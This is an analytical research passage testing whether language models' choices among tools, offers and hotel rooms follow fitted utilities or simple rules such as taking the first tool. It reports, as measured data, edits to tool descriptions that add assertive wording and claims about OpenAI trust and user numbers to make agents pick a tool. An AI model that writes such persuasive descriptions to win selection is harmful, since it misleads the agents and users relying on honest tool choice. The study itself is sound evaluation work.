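A language model might follow a rule of taking the first tool unless another fits the request better. This matches much of what Li and colleagues observed, since the models usually took the first tool when only the names differed but switched when only the second could fulfill the request.

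But such a rule can look almost exactly like a Bradley-Terry model once an evaluator averages over list orders. Suppose tool A alone fits 20% of requests best, A and B fit another 20% equally well and better than C, and all three fit the remaining 60% equally well. A model that follows the rule then produces these shares, compared with those from Luce's rule with strengths of 2.25 for A, 1.5 for B and 1 for C.

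| Toolset | Shares under the rule | Shares under Luce's rule |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60%, 40% | 60%, 40% |
| B and C | 60%, 40% | 60%, 40% |
| A and C | 70%, 30% | 69%, 31% |
| A, B and C | 50%, 30%, 20% | 47%, 32%, 21% |

The chooser has no graded preferences. The results for each order show this immediately, because A wins every trial against B when it comes first and 20% of trials when it comes second. Without separating the orders, an evaluator would need thousands of trials to detect the 1-point error in the pairs, and would find the prediction for three tools impressive.

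In one hotel-booking experiment, a model's choices followed a simple rule. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, asked three models to book one of two rooms in 240 dilemmas and fitted a logit model with a weight for each feature, including price. When the prompt described the user as a student travelling as cheaply as possible, Gemini 3.1 Pro took the cheaper room every time. The fit then has no finite solution, and "take the cheaper room" describes the behaviour completely.

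When the prompt gave no information about the user, the same language model traded features off against each other, and the logit model fit its choices well. The same language model can therefore behave as if it had utilities under one prompt and follow a rule under another.

### The parts of a description do not add up

A developer editing a tool description usually wants to know how much each sentence contributes. The simplest assumption, which a conditional logit makes, is that each part adds a fixed amount to the log-odds. Faghih and colleagues built their combined edit from six parts they had also tested separately: the assertive sentence, a lengthened description, a usage example, and claims about OpenAI's trust in the tool, its active maintenance and its number of users. To test the assumption, we added up the six parts' log-odds against the original description and compared the total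 with the combined edit's measured log-odds. The table shows each edit's share against the original.

| Model | Assertive sentence alone | Combined edit if the parts added up | Combined edit, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 99% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95% | 99% | 94% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85% | 94% | 47% |
| o4-mini | 100% | 100% | 55% |

For o4-mini, the assertive sentence alone always beats the original, but the combined edit that contains it barely does. Even without the assertive sentence, the sum of the other five parts predicts a share of 99.9%. For GPT-4o-mini, five of the six parts beat the original separately, but all six combined lose to it. The combined edit does no better against the original than the assertive sentence alone for any of the ten models, including the other six in the preprint.

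This is a failure of additive utilities. It doesn't by itself count against Bradley-Terry, which gives each complete description its own number and assumes nothing about how that number depends on the description's parts. The evidence against Bradley-Terry for o4-mini comes from comparing the combined edit with several rivals.

Length may be the cause, as it may be for o4-mini's poor Bradley-Terry fit. Sentence order could also matter, because the assertive sentence comes last when Faghih and colleagues test it alone but first in the combined edit. Removing the parts one at a time and testing the assertive sentence in both positions would show which explanation is right. Until someone does that, a developer can't safely predict the effect of a new combination from the effects of its parts.

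### Telling the explanations apart

Most of the patterns fit more than one explanation, but fairly simple experiments could separate them.

| Pattern | Explanations it favours | Experiment that would separate them |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini's combined edit beats a strong rival but barely beats a weak one | Several rankings, or a position effect specific to that edit | Sample each request many times in each order, and check whether the edit loses to both rivals on the same requests |
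| The preference for separate fields weakens when the request gives a path | Utility that depends on the request, or a rule about fit | Change the request in small steps, and see whether the shares move gradually or jump |
| Gemini favours the description that fewer tools have | Utility that depends on the toolset, or a rule of picking the odd one out | Offer three tools whose descriptions all differ, so that none is the odd one out |
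| Models take the first tool when only names differ | A rule, or weak utilities under a strong position effect | Make one tool gradually better, and see whether picks from second place rise smoothly |

Even these experiments could leave room for argument, because a sufficiently flexible utility can imitate any pattern of choices. Buchanan and Foster point out that within one fixed prompt, constant odds between options follow automatically. Any set of shares from a single list fits Luce's rule perfectly if each tool's strength equals its share. The claim that a utility exists is therefore testable only when the same numbers have to work for several lists. Utilities that can change with every list and request fit any result, so they predict nothing. For example, picking the odd one out can be described as a rule or as a utility with a bonus for rarity, and the two descriptions differ only in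 what they predict for untried lists.

Evidence from inside the model could narrow the possibilities, and sometimes the model's design is enough. Kev-4B, for example, scores each option separately, so each option has a score that doesn't depend on the others. This isn't guaranteed for a model that reads all the tools in one prompt.

For such models, Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes, simple formulas that estimate an outcome's utility from the model's hidden states (the numbers it computes while reading the text). In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as utilities fitted directly to the choices. This shows that the hidden states contain information about which outcomes the model will prefer, but not that the model uses that information to choose. To show that, an experimenter would have to change the hidden states in the direction the probe identifies and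 check that the choices change as predicted.

In a standard language model, the hidden state at each word depends only on the text up to that word. Tool definitions usually come before the user's request, so the hidden states at a tool's description can't reflect the request or any tool listed later. A preference that depends on either must form afterwards, at the latest when the model starts to write the tool's name. If a probe at that point gave a tool the same value whatever else was in the list, this would be evidence for a fixed utility. If the value fell whenever a near-copy joined the list, the utility would depend on the toolset. If the probe could recover only the tool's position and whether it fits the request, a rule would describe the model's choices better than a utility.

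The same fact limits how literally one can take a mixture of rankings. A model that answers without reasoning first does the same computation every time it receives the same prompt, and chance enters only when it samples its answer. It therefore can't switch rankings between trials before it has written anything. A model that reasons first could switch rankings in a more literal sense, because its sampled reasoning differs from trial to trial. Chawla and colleagues say that their rankings describe behaviour and imply nothing about the mechanism, but they suggest analysing such reasoning to check whether the mixture's components are real.

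### Is an approximate utility good enough?

One could reply that a utility can be useful without being real. For o4-mini, ten numbers predict the shares fairly well in every pair that doesn't involve the combined edit. In the money experiments, different questions rarely favoured opposite offers. The logit model of hotel choices by Reusens and colleagues had a pseudo-R² (a measure of fit that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.63 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.80 for GPT-4o and 0.92 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, although they did not test it on choices left out of the fit.

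The reply is right about prediction under conditions like those already tested. The failures occur with a new combination of sentences, a different mix of descriptions in the list, or the same request in another format. A developer or evaluator most needs predictions in these cases, because the tested cases already have measured shares. An approximate utility is most useful when the tools differ a lot and the lists and requests stay much the same.

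Approximate predictions aren't enough to support conclusions about values, because those conclusions often depend on the size of the utilities as well as their order. Mazeika and colleagues used fitted utilities to calculate how many lives in one country GPT-4o would trade for a life in another. The equivalent calculation for hotel rooms was sensitive to the prompt. Reusens and colleagues estimated that Llama 3.3 70B would pay 1,874 Hong Kong dollars a night for access to the hotel's club, but only 864 when they removed the part of the prompt that listed the club's breakfast and cocktails.

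Gemini's figure for the same feature was 849 dollars with no information about the user, and 92,562 dollars when the prompt said that the user's company was paying for everything. The second figure is so large because the estimate divides the weight on club access by the weight on price, and Gemini sensibly gave price little weight when the user didn't have to pay. Both figures describe how the model chose for a particular user, not a fixed value that the model itself places on the club.
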